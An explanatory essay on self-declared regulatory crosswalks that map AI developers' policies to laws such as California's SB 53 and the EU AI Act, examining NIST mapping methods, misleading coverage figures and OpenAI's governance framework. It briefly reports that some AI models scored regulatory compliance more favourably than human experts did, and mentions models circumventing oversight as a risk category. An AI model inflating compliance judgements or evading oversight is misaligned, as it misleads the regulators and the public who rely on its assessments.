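# Self-declared regulatory crosswalks and the risk of compliance claims without substance

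## What a regulatory crosswalk is and why companies publish them

A regulatory crosswalk matches parts of one document to parts of another, such as the duties in a statute to the passages of a company's policy that address them. Regulators and compliance staff have long used crosswalks in fields such as cybersecurity and health privacy, and developers of the most advanced AI models now publish documents that serve the same purpose for new AI safety laws. A crosswalk is self-declared when the company it describes wrote it and vouches for it, with no outside check.

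Each entry in a crosswalk is a row. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, lists ten topics that a large AI developer must cover in a public document. The seventh, in the statute's text as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces it, is cybersecurity for the weights of unreleased models. (Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training; whoever copies them has the model.) In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026, one entry carries the heading "Protection of unreleased model weights". Side by side, the two make this row:

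| Obligation (SB 53) | Commitment (OpenAI) | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Describe, publish and follow practices that keep insiders and outsiders from altering or moving unreleased weights without permission | Encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, access controls such as multi-party approval, physical security at hosting sites | The commitment meets the obligation |

Some crosswalks are tables that run for pages. OpenAI's has no table. Its introduction describes the whole document as "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several AI laws, and its headings are close to the legal wording, so that readers can match its sections to the laws' requirements themselves.

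A crosswalk's author can be the body that wrote one of the two documents. In February 2016, the US health department's enforcement office, the HHS Office for Civil Rights, published *HIPAA Security Rule Crosswalk to NIST Cybersecurity Framework*, which maps its own rule on the security of electronic health records to a general cybersecurity framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. NIST (2023) mapped its framework for AI risk to AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore. Such an author knows what its own clauses mean but does not always understand those in the other document.

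Independent analysts make crosswalks too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) places excerpts from twelve companies' policies beside related clauses of SB 53 and the EU's code for AI developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) has a similar table, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) compares California's statute with New York's. These analysts gain little from overstating how well a policy matches a law, but they mostly see only what companies choose to publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is also not a complete outsider, since it introduced the idea of such company policies in 2023.

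Companies also write crosswalks that assess their own practices. These self-declared crosswalks need separate attention because a company knows its practices better than any analyst and has the most to gain from a favourable reading. A crosswalk is not self-declared just because a company wrote it. Microsoft, for example, compiled a mapping between NIST's AI framework and an international standard, but it compared two public texts and made no claim about its own conduct. NIST includes that mapping in its *Crosswalk Documents*, a list of submissions that its staff review for accuracy about NIST's own framework. Inclusion does not mean that NIST endorses the other document or that the mapping fully covers either one.

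### The documents that crosswalks connect

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it binds everyone it covers. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which are broadly risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation (METR, 2026). New York and Illinois have passed similar statutes that take effect on 1 January 2027.

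The EU AI Act is a statute in the same sense. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to carry this risk if it took more than 10^25 operations to train. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

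A code of practice supplies a method of compliance where a statute leaves it open. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the AI Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks without making clear what that means in practice. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted, sets out steps such as defining measurable tiers of risk before deciding whether to release a model. Signing is voluntary, but according to the European Commission in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers who sign can show that they comply with the Act by adhering to the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it must show that it complies with the Act by some other adequate means.

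No statute requires organisations to follow a voluntary standard, but they often adopt one because buyers or agencies expect it. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), now under revision, divides the work of handling AI risk into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and has no certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), allows for certification. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles, reviews and internal audits through which an organisation runs its AI work. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), an accredited outside body can certify an organisation, typically for three years with annual checks. The certificate covers the organisation's processes and does not assess any particular model.

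A safety framework is a developer's own policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its most capable models. The first appeared in September 2023, and METR counted twelve by December 2025. A typical framework names dangerous capabilities, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and explains how the company will test for them and which safeguards it will then apply. The frameworks vary considerably in how specific they are. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. The researchers acknowledge that the criteria are demanding for a young field, but a company that adopted every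 leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54%.

SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework, and some keep the document they write to comply with the law separate from their own policy. Anthropic, for instance, has a compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and keeps its older safety framework as a voluntary policy.

### Why anyone draws one up

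The strongest reason is probably that the documents overlap and nobody wants to do the same work several times. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies four measures, including a regularly updated safety framework, that recur in American and international rules for developers of the most advanced models. Dhiman describes organisations that run separate tracks for certification, internal risk management and legal compliance, which duplicates controls and fragments accountability. With a crosswalk, one risk assessment can serve as evidence under several headings. OpenAI, for example, uses one kind of report on each model for both the EU Code and SB 53, which have different names for it.

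SB 53 concerns "catastrophic" risk and the AI Act "systemic" risk, so engineers, lawyers and officials need a way to tell when they are discussing the same thing. The HHS Office for Civil Rights recommended its crosswalk partly because it gave organisations a common language for describing their security work to staff and outsiders. A shared word can also hide a real difference. In METR's comparison of the laws, harmful manipulation is on the EU's list of risks but not on California's.

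Crosswalks also expose gaps, provided that the author leaves them in. In the health department's table, the row on receiving threat information from information-sharing forums has the entry "No direct analog" for the health rule. A hospital that had built its security programme around the health rule would learn from that row that the general framework includes a practice that the rule does not. Some of the health rule's requirements on documentation and organisation, in turn, matched nothing in the framework, and the office warned organisations not to rely entirely on the crosswalk for compliance.

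A regulator short of staff can use a crosswalk as an index. An official in California who wants to check one duty under SB 53 can turn to the page where a company addresses it without reading the whole policy. The EU expects to save effort in a similar way. The European Commission (2025) announced that, for companies that sign the Code, it would focus enforcement on monitoring their adherence to it. But an index saves time only if it is accurate, and a self-declared crosswalk is compiled by the company being regulated.

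### Four claims in one row

A reader of the row on model weights may conclude that the two documents correspond, that OpenAI has promised something, that OpenAI does what it promised, or that doing it reduces the risk. The usual verbs don't distinguish these four claims. For example, OpenAI (2026) announced a framework to explain how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements", where "align" could mean any of the four.

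A crosswalk can go from comparing two texts to suggesting compliance, even when it carries a disclaimer. *Mapping HIPAA to CRR* (2018) compares the same health rule with the Cyber Resilience Review, a set of questions about an organisation's ability to withstand cyberattacks. It cautions that the mappings do not "imply or guarantee" compliance with any law, but it also reports that the review covers the health rule completely and concludes that organisations could use the review as "an indication of their compliance". Complete coverage means only that the review's questions address everything the rule requires, and an organisation's answers may still show that it does not comply.

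Anyone with both documents can check whether they correspond, and often they do so only in part. SB 53 covers the transfer of weights by insiders as well as outsiders. OpenAI's entry on weights includes access controls, but staff screening and monitoring come under a separate heading, so the two entries together match the law more closely than the first does alone. Some matches are much looser. One row of Microsoft's crosswalk, which NIST hosts, pairs a required outcome, that the system be "demonstrated to be safe" before deployment, with ISO clauses on event logs, monitoring, testing and risk assessment. This match is loose because a company could carry out all of these activities and find that its system is unsafe.

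A company's passage can also address the same topic as a legal requirement while committing the company to very little. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and OpenAI matches this with a statement that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". OpenAI's entry on model weights is firmer, because it describes the protections as already in place and SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks they scored use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including a pause in development.

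A crosswalk can show only what a company has promised and how those promises correspond to regulatory requirements, because both of its columns contain only text. Checking whether OpenAI encrypts its model weights and requires more than one person to approve access would take logs, inspections and interviews with staff. Companies' record on earlier promises gives some reason to check. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found AI companies had fulfilled voluntary commitments inconsistently and had done worst on the security of model weights. However, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which judged companies by their public disclosures, notes that a company may keep a commitment without publishing evidence of it, so a low score may reflect a lack of disclosure more than a broken promise.

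Even if a company does what it says, its measures may not work. Encryption and multi-party approval may stop an ordinary criminal but not a foreign intelligence service, and OpenAI's entry on model weights does not specify which attackers the measures should withstand. Outside checks may not settle this either. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but METR notes that the auditor will check whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, not whether its models are safe.

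## How a mapping is made and what it leaves out

Whoever writes a row of a crosswalk has to decide whether two passages correspond, and how. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out NIST's method for this in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*. They wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy documents but expect it to work for other kinds of text. Their main complaint is that many existing mappings link two items without recording how they are related. For example, a mapping might connect one standard's identity governance control (a control is a specific safeguard or procedure) to the account management control in NIST's security catalogue. The link alone doesn't show whether the two controls are equivalent, whether one is a component or prerequisite of the other, or whether they merely overlap. The reader still has to study both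 documents, so the mapping saves only a little time.

They also object to mapping A to B in the abstract, without writing down why or for whom. The experts who make a mapping may understand the terms differently from the people who use it later.

### NIST's three steps

The method starts with a use case, which the author writes down before comparing any passages. The use case states who will use the mapping and why, what kinds of items the mapping compares, in which direction it runs and how exhaustive it will be. One sentence can be enough. A company mapping its policy to SB 53 might write that officials need to find the passage that addresses each duty, or that customers need to know whether the company complies. A table that works well for the officials could still serve the customers poorly.

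The use case also determines how detailed the mapping should be. If a document has 10 broad items, 100 narrower ones and 1,000 very specific ones, mapping all 1,000 may take more time than the result is worth, while mapping the 10 is quick but less useful. Scarfone and colleagues advise authors to record only the strongest direct relationships in most cases, because a mapping full of tenuous ones loses its value. This is sensible for engineers looking for guidance, but in a compliance document it makes a missing row ambiguous, since the author may have found no match or one too weak to list.

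The next step is to choose a relationship style. NIST reserves the term "concept crosswalk" for the least detailed style, although most people, including NIST's own AI staff, call any such mapping a crosswalk. A concept crosswalk records only that two items are related. It works as a pointer to further reading or as a first draft. It is also the most subjective of the four styles NIST defines.

A supportive mapping records whether one item helps to achieve another. The author can add that the supporting item is an example of how to achieve the other (there are other ways), that it is integral (there is no other way) or that it must come first. The mapping can also record that two items are identical in wording, equivalent in meaning or contrary to each other. A structural mapping only records which items sit under which headings, usually within one document.

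The set-theory style is the most useful for judging compliance. It treats each item as a set of things and asks how the two sets relate. Suppose that a law requires developers to test each new model, before release, for the help it could give with biological and chemical weapons. Five invented commitments would relate to that obligation as follows:

| Commitment | Relation to the obligation | Does it meet the obligation? |
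|---|---|---|
| Test each new model for help with biological and chemical weapons | Equal | Fully |
| Test each new model for help with biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks | Superset | Fully |
| Test each new model for help with biological weapons | Subset | In part |
| Test each new model for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks | Intersects with | In part |
| Encrypt stored model weights | No relationship | No |

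The author must also give the basis for the comparison, which can be the wording, the meaning or the result of carrying out the two items. NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks contain almost the same sentence about managing identities and credentials, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The two sentences only intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if both words cover the same people. The basis matters when a company maps its own policy to a law, because copying a statute's phrases into the policy brings the wording closer without changing what the company will do. Comparing results is harder, but closer to what a regulator wants to know.

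In the last step, the author evaluates the pairs and records a reason for each. Scarfone and colleagues recommend starting with a sample and asking other experts to review it, to reduce the effect of one person's bias. They also suggest comparing the items in the opposite direction, which can reveal relationships the author missed.

A mapping is much easier to challenge when it records a reason than when it only pairs two clause numbers. One example links the component that signs digital certificates for devices to a requirement to bind identities to credentials. The entry labels the component "integral to" the requirement and explains that a signed certificate ties a device's credential to its identity. An engineer who disagrees with the mapping can dispute that explanation.

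### What a coverage figure counts

Suppose that a law contains 40 obligations and a company's crosswalk has a row for 36 of them. The company can truthfully report coverage of 90%. An expert then works through the crosswalk and assigns a set relation to each row:

| Relation of the commitment to the obligation | Obligations | Share of all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal or superset (fully meets it) | 10 | 25% |
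| Intersects with (overlaps in part) | 20 | 50% |
| Subset (narrower than the obligation) | 6 | 15% |
| No row | 4 | 10% |

Both figures are correct. The 90% is the share of obligations that have a row, and the 25% is the share that the paired commitment fully meets. In the other 26 rows, the commitment leaves out part of what the law requires. If the company published a plain crosswalk, a reader could not tell which rows those were.

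Giving half credit for each partial match would produce a third figure, (10 + 13) / 40, or 57.5%. Half is arbitrary, though, because a partial match can cover nearly all of an obligation or almost none of it. *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024) describes NIST's public catalogue of mappings, which lets mapping authors add a score for the strength of each relationship. The score is optional and subjective, and NIST prescribes no method for calculating it.

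The 25% figure could also be too low. In the weapons example, a company might promise biological testing in one passage and chemical testing in another. Each commitment is a subset of the obligation, but together they meet it. An expert therefore has to compare the obligation with all the relevant commitments combined. If a crosswalk lists several passages in one row without explanation, the reader has to make that comparison.

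A company can raise its coverage just by using broader rows. If it grouped the 40 obligations under eight headings of five, it would need only one matching passage under each heading to fill the table. A crosswalk that NIST hosts between its AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk management, has only four rows, one for each of the framework's functions. Rows that broad are unlikely to be blank. The crosswalk does include a note that one ISO clause, on communication and consultation, matches nothing in NIST's framework.

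### Why overlap does not chain

Joining two existing crosswalks is faster than making a new one, but it can link documents that have nothing in common. If one table links a company's policy to a standard and another links the standard to a law, the company might wrongly conclude that its policy addresses the law. Suppose the policy covers staff training and access control, the standard covers access control and incident logs, and the law covers incident logs and reports to a regulator. The policy overlaps the standard on access control, and the standard overlaps the law on incident logs, but the policy and the law share nothing.

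Some relations can be chained. If the policy contains everything in the standard and the standard contains everything in the law, then the policy contains everything in the law. The inference fails when the direction of containment changes partway. A broad clause on "security" can contain both a commitment to encrypt data and a duty to screen staff, even though the two have nothing else in common.

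The relation "intersects with" does not record which parts overlap, so nobody can repair a broken chain from the table alone. Scarfone and colleagues ran into the same limit when converting set relations into supportive ones. In their method, "equal" automatically becomes "equivalent", and "subset of" becomes "supports", with the supporting item marked as integral. For "intersects with", an expert has to re-examine the documents.

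NIST's catalogue has a tool that joins mappings through a NIST document they have in common. Keller and colleagues give the example of a requirement in one security guide that links to an entry in NIST's catalogue of controls, which in turn links to four outcomes in the cybersecurity framework. An analyst can then read those four closely and skip the rest. They describe such derived links as neither verified nor authoritative, and warn that carrying out one item does not mean complying with the other, even where the relation is "equal". In a crosswalk, "equal" is a person's judgement, so it may not chain as it does in mathematics, because one author may have judged by wording and the next by meaning.

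### The NIST to ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk

The crosswalk that Microsoft compiled between NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, is a good test case because organisations use both documents. The crosswalk, published on NIST's site, lists at least one ISO clause for each of the 72 specific outcomes under the framework's four functions. No row states how the outcome and the clause are related or why they were matched. This makes it a concept crosswalk in the strict sense. Scarfone and colleagues note that the use case is then the only source of context, but this crosswalk states no use case. Another crosswalk that NIST hosts, on two ISO standards about AI life cycles and applications, opens with its purpose, which is to highlight common ground and show where NIST's framework can inform the standards' users.

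The row on demonstrating that a system is safe is a loose match, but other rows are looser. Here are three of them, with the outcomes shortened:

| Outcome in NIST's framework | ISO/IEC 42001 clauses in the same row |
|---|---|
| Map 1.5: determine and document the organisation's risk tolerances | Objective (6.1.1) |
| Measure 2.7: evaluate and document the system's security and resilience | Data for development; roles and responsibilities; alignment with other policies; impact assessment process; objectives for responsible development; documentation of design; objectives for responsible use |
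| Manage 2.4: have mechanisms and assigned responsibilities for deactivating systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use | Intended use; information for users; technical documentation; processes for responsible design |

The row on risk tolerances lists only one clause, which is titled "General" in other rows of the same crosswalk. The row does not specify whether an organisation must set a limit on the risk it will accept or only go through a planning process in which it might set one.

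The security row lists seven clauses, none of which has "security" or "testing" in its title. The ISO clause on verification and validation seems an obvious candidate, but it appears in the safety row instead. Perhaps the compiler expected the clause on "alignment with other policies" to lead readers to the organisation's security policy, but the mapping doesn't explain the choice.

The row on deactivation matches a working mechanism mostly with clauses about documents. A company could describe a system's intended use, inform its users and complete the technical file, and still find in an emergency that nobody has the authority or the means to switch the system off. The clause on responsible design might require such a mechanism, but a reader would have to check the standard itself to find out.

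The same table shows how chaining goes wrong. The clause on information for users appears both in the deactivation row and in a row on letting users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes. Anyone who joined the two rows through that clause would link deactivation to an appeals process.

The crosswalk can have these gaps and still be correct as a list of places to look, which requires only some real connection within each pair. The problem is treating such a list as evidence of compliance, which descriptions of crosswalks encourage. For example, Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* presents that crosswalk, which NIST made with Singapore's media regulator, as a guide to using one framework to meet the other's criteria.

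Blank rows would help readers see where a match ends. In NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, which covers a standard on assessing the impact of AI systems, 8 of the 19 rows are blank, including all four on managing risks after an organisation has found them. The standard has a narrower subject than ISO/IEC 42001, which probably explains most of the blanks, but an organisation relying on the standard would still know that it needed something else to manage those risks.

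### Outdated versions and limited checks

The heading of the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk refers to the final draft of the standard. A US standards committee and NIST presented a crosswalk to the standard at a joint event in September 2023 (INCITS/NIST, 2023), and the standard was published that December. A final draft usually changes little before publication, so the harm is probably small, but a careful user would have to compare the two versions to be sure. NIST also based its first crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, from January 2023, on a final draft. The replacement appeared in August 2025.

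Laws change too. Dhiman reports that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. For most stand-alone systems, the date moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Colorado repealed and replaced its AI statute the same year. A company's crosswalk to either law would need revision even if the company had changed nothing, and each new edition of the company's own policy can make the column describing that policy out of date.

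The ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk also contains errors. It labels clause B.2.2 "AI policy" in several rows and "Customers" in another, and it once gives the clause on AI roles and responsibilities the title "Management review inputs". These errors are minor, but they remain on a government website. NIST's staff check that a crosswalk accurately reflects NIST's own framework, but the errors are all in the ISO column.

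Another obstacle is that ISO charges for its standards. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a manual for an AI coding tool, maps its advice to seventeen outside frameworks. It labels its clause numbers for one ISO security standard "unverified" because only secondary summaries of that standard were available. Other crosswalks may rely on such summaries without saying so.

NIST's catalogue of cybersecurity and privacy mappings, which is separate from its page of AI crosswalks, has a more formal procedure. NIST invites submissions from document owners, software vendors, service providers, educators and others with expertise. It confirms who sent each mapping, checks it against a set format and opens it to public comment for 30 days. If NIST owns both documents, it also validates the claims, and the catalogue labels the mapping "bilateral". Other mappings are labelled "unilateral",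 meaning NIST has not validated the author's claims. Keller and colleagues add that using a mapping does not demonstrate that an organisation complies with anything.

Their advice on choosing between rival mappings works less well for self-declared ones. They say users should generally prefer a mapping by the owner of the outside document, who presumably knows it best. But the "document" in NIST's catalogue can also be a product or a service, so a vendor that maps its own product to NIST's controls counts as an owner. In that case the rule favours the author who gains most from a generous reading, and the label "unilateral" is the more useful guide.

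### Risk to whom?

Two passages can match in topic, wording and version and still protect different people. A lender that uses AI to score loan applications might define risk as anything that threatens its own objectives, such as bad debts, fines or a damaged reputation. If the system wrongly rejects a small group of applicants, the lender may lose little, while some of the applicants lose the chance to buy a home. A crosswalk row pairing the lender's "risk assessment" with a legal duty to assess risks to people's rights would look like a close match.

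The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) found this problem in the international standards for AI. Its 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, says these standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas standards for the AI Act must address risks to individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights. It describes ISO/IEC 42001 as "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act. The brief gives its writers' own views, but the Commission's *General FAQ* reaches much the same conclusion about the standard's goals and definitions. That is why the Commission asked for a new standard on quality management, the system of procedures by which a provider of high-risk AI keeps its products within the law.

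The mismatch is only partial, so in NIST's terms ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act intersect. ISO/IEC 42001 has clauses on assessing impacts on individuals and society. According to CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), its scope includes helping an organization meet regulatory requirements and use AI responsibly while "pursuing its objectives". In 2023 the JRC's *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* found that the international standards under consideration already covered part of the proposed Act.

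A more practical difference between ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act is how much the organisation may decide for itself. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a standard written to support the Act cannot let providers make arbitrary choices, such as selecting from a list of controls, as ISO/IEC 42001 allows. Dhiman adds that the ISO standard governs an organisation while the Act's high-risk duties apply to particular systems, so a company-wide control may not satisfy a duty about one product. The two can also assign different levels of risk to the same system. A credit-scoring system is high-risk under the Act because of its purpose, even if the lender's own measurements suggest little remaining risk.

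In January 2024, the law firm DLA Piper, in *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (2024), expected ISO/IEC 42001 to become a harmonised standard, which gives companies a legal presumption that they meet the matching parts of the Act. The European committee in charge instead moved away from the international texts. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, reported that the committee, citing the specific European context, had declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with the international bodies.

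The quality management standard EN 18286 came out in July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the Act. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), uses "quality" to mean compliance with the Act's requirements for providers and includes explicit requirements on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The presumption of conformity applies only after the Commission has reviewed a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. CEN also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in 2026, so a standard labelled "EN" in a crosswalk row was not necessarily written for the Act.

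The draft of EN 18286 has one annex that maps it to ISO/IEC 42001 and another that maps it to the Act. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), the British edition, also explains the correspondence with the ISO standard. These annexes should help companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 see what they can reuse. But a company can't combine the two mappings to show that its ISO certificate, which covers its management processes, also satisfies the Act, because the parts of EN 18286 that overlap with the ISO standard may not be the parts that overlap with the Act.

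### How far mappers agree

If crosswalks depend so heavily on judgement, two competent people might produce different ones. Few studies have measured this. The most direct, *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, compared policy documents under 15 headings such as safety testing and data quality. Five AI models scored the similarity of nine pairs of documents under each heading, from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical), and three AI safety researchers scored two of the same pairs.

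Semitsu and colleagues conclude that the researchers agreed well. The averages support this conclusion, but the individual scores are more mixed. All three researchers gave the same score in 8 of the 30 comparisons, but in another 8 the standard deviation was above 1 point. When they compared the British institute's research agenda with the US government's AI action plan on security, their scores were 0, 2 and 3, ranging from almost nothing in common to partly consistent. The researchers also worked from the same extracts and summaries, so three people who read the full documents independently would probably have agreed less.

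The models' scores differed from the researchers' by 1 to 2 points on average, and the choice of model affected the result more than the choice of researcher. The five models were all open-weight, some were small, and none received a detailed scoring guide or worked examples, so stronger models with better instructions might do better. The experiment also measured how similar documents were, which is easier than deciding whether a commitment meets an obligation.

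*AIReg-Bench* (2025) comes closer to that question because it compares AI models with human experts at scoring compliance with AI regulation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model at the time, gave the same score as the median expert in 72 of 120 cases, and most of its other scores were close. Some other models tended to score compliance higher than the experts did, even though the prompts were designed to discourage flattery and easy agreement. A company that used such a model to draft its crosswalk would get errors mostly in its own favour and would have little reason to look for them.

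Developers can limit what a model contributes. In *AspisAI* (2026), a system for monitoring compliance with several standards, a language model only proposes links between requirements. A separate program with fixed rules accepts a link if both requirements exist, the type of relationship is allowed and the link is consistent with references published by NIST. This should catch invented clause numbers, a common failure of language models, but it can't catch weak matches already in the published references. Where those references list pairs of clauses without explaining why they match, the program also has no recorded reason to check the model's proposal against.

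## What AI companies' compliance frameworks say

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both California and EU law. It is the framework that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish. It is also OpenAI's public summary of the safety and security framework that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must maintain. The European AI Office receives each update of the full framework, so its officials may know more than the public, which has only the summary.

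OpenAI uses one document for both laws, and in it "systemic" covers both the risks that SB 53 calls catastrophic and those that the AI Act calls systemic. This saves repetition, but readers can't always tell which law a passage addresses. The entry on loss of control repeats SB 53's list of crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft) that a model might commit on its own. The entry on harmful manipulation is presumably there for the EU, since California's list of risks doesn't include it.

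OpenAI's merged definition also differs slightly from California's. The statute, which xAI (2025) quotes in its own framework, covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, while OpenAI's definition mentions "greater than 50 fatalities" and no injuries. The omission probably doesn't change what the definition covers, because OpenAI introduces the figure with "including" and states elsewhere that "systemic" covers everything SB 53 calls catastrophic. But OpenAI published no clause-by-clause table putting the two definitions side by side, so a reader has to find the statute to notice the difference.

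Stelling and colleagues point out that SB 53 also requires frameworks to cover models that a company uses internally. OpenAI's framework covers internal use "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight, but it doesn't list the cases.

### Five passages from OpenAI's framework

A commitment is firm if some event would break it. It is discretionary if OpenAI could do nothing and still keep it. A bare reference names a standard without explaining what the company took from it. Here are five passages sorted on that basis:

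| Passage | Type | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a changelog, with changes and justifications, within 30 days of a material update | Firm commitment | A material update with no published entry after 30 days |
| Assess the framework at least once every 12 months | Firm commitment | A year without an assessment |
| Hold back a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further safeguards reduce it enough | Firm commitment, but "acceptable" has no fixed meaning | Release of a model that OpenAI itself judged too risky |
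| "May solicit and obtain" input from outside experts | Discretionary commitment | Nothing |
| Approach "informed by" ISO 42001 and NIST's AI framework | Bare reference | Nothing |

The changelog is the easiest of these for an outsider to check, because both the document and the deadline are public. OpenAI promises to justify material changes and list what changed, which is slightly more than California requires. Zhu (2026) points out in *Silent Revision* that SB 53 requires the justification but not the list.

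The list matters because companies often leave changes out. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' safety frameworks. For 64% of the material changes, the company's own account of the revision did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. For 30%, the account did not mention the general type of commitment at all. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were more likely to leave out a weakening (70%) than a strengthening (52%). The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because an AI model did the first round of coding and only Zhu, who had designed the coding scheme, checked it. SB 53 does not define "material," so OpenAI decides, at least at first, which edits need an entry.

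The commitment to a yearly assessment is firm but much harder to check. OpenAI carries out the assessment itself, and its legal team considers factors such as new laws, new model capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. The framework contains no promise to publish the result or have an outsider review it. OpenAI promises to write and implement a remediation plan if the assessment finds that the company has not adhered to the EU Code, but it makes no equivalent promise for SB 53.

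The rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk is potentially the most important sentence in the document, but its force depends on what OpenAI will accept, and the document sets no fixed limit. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm, judges whether its safeguards are sufficient and allows for "appropriate safety margins". This weakness is common. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because the thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

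Verb tense matters too. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. That is a good, cautious practice, but the sentence describes the past and does not commit OpenAI to doing the same with the next model. The entry on model weights is in the present tense, which Zhu counts as a full commitment because policies normally use the present tense to describe standing practice.

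Some of OpenAI's firmly worded commitments require very little of it. For its most capable models, OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether to update the report on each model's risks. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if it judges the model similarly safe or safer. OpenAI could therefore keep this promise for years without updating a report.

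The reference to standards falls furthest short of the matching obligation. The Governor of California (2025) summarizes SB 53 as requiring a large developer to describe how it has incorporated national and international standards into its framework. The phrase "informed by" shows that OpenAI considered ISO 42001 and the NIST framework, but not which clauses it adopted or what it does differently as a result. The document's security section is more precise, citing certification to ISO 27001, an information security standard, and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. A customer could ask to see that certificate or audit report, but would have nothing comparable to request for ISO 42001.

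### Risk tiers without consequences

OpenAI is most specific about tiers of dangerous capability. It describes three for cyberattacks. At the first, a model gives help equivalent to public resources or assists with known methods of attack. At the second, it removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. At the third, a model with tools can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a single high-level goal.

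These descriptions give testers something to look for. OpenAI calls them "measurable thresholds", which echoes the Code's requirement, quoted by METR, that risk tiers be measurable. But the descriptions contain no numbers, and two competent testers could disagree about whether a target was reasonably hardened.

The weapons tiers are headed "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), but the second and third tiers describe only chemical and biological threats. OpenAI explains that much of the relevant nuclear knowledge is classified and that a nuclear weapon also requires fissile material and specialised equipment. It promises further research on nuclear and radiological threats. Someone compiling a crosswalk from the headings alone would record a full match with SB 53's list of weapons, although the higher tiers cover only part of it.

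OpenAI defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires signatories to define them for each systemic risk they identify, and OpenAI identifies manipulation as one. It calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This has some merit because an influence campaign depends on how people use a model at scale, which is difficult to reproduce in a test. The argument explains why OpenAI has no tiers, but the Code still requires them. To its credit, OpenAI openly discloses the gap, but the disclosure is a paragraph under a heading, which a reader could easily mistake for coverage.

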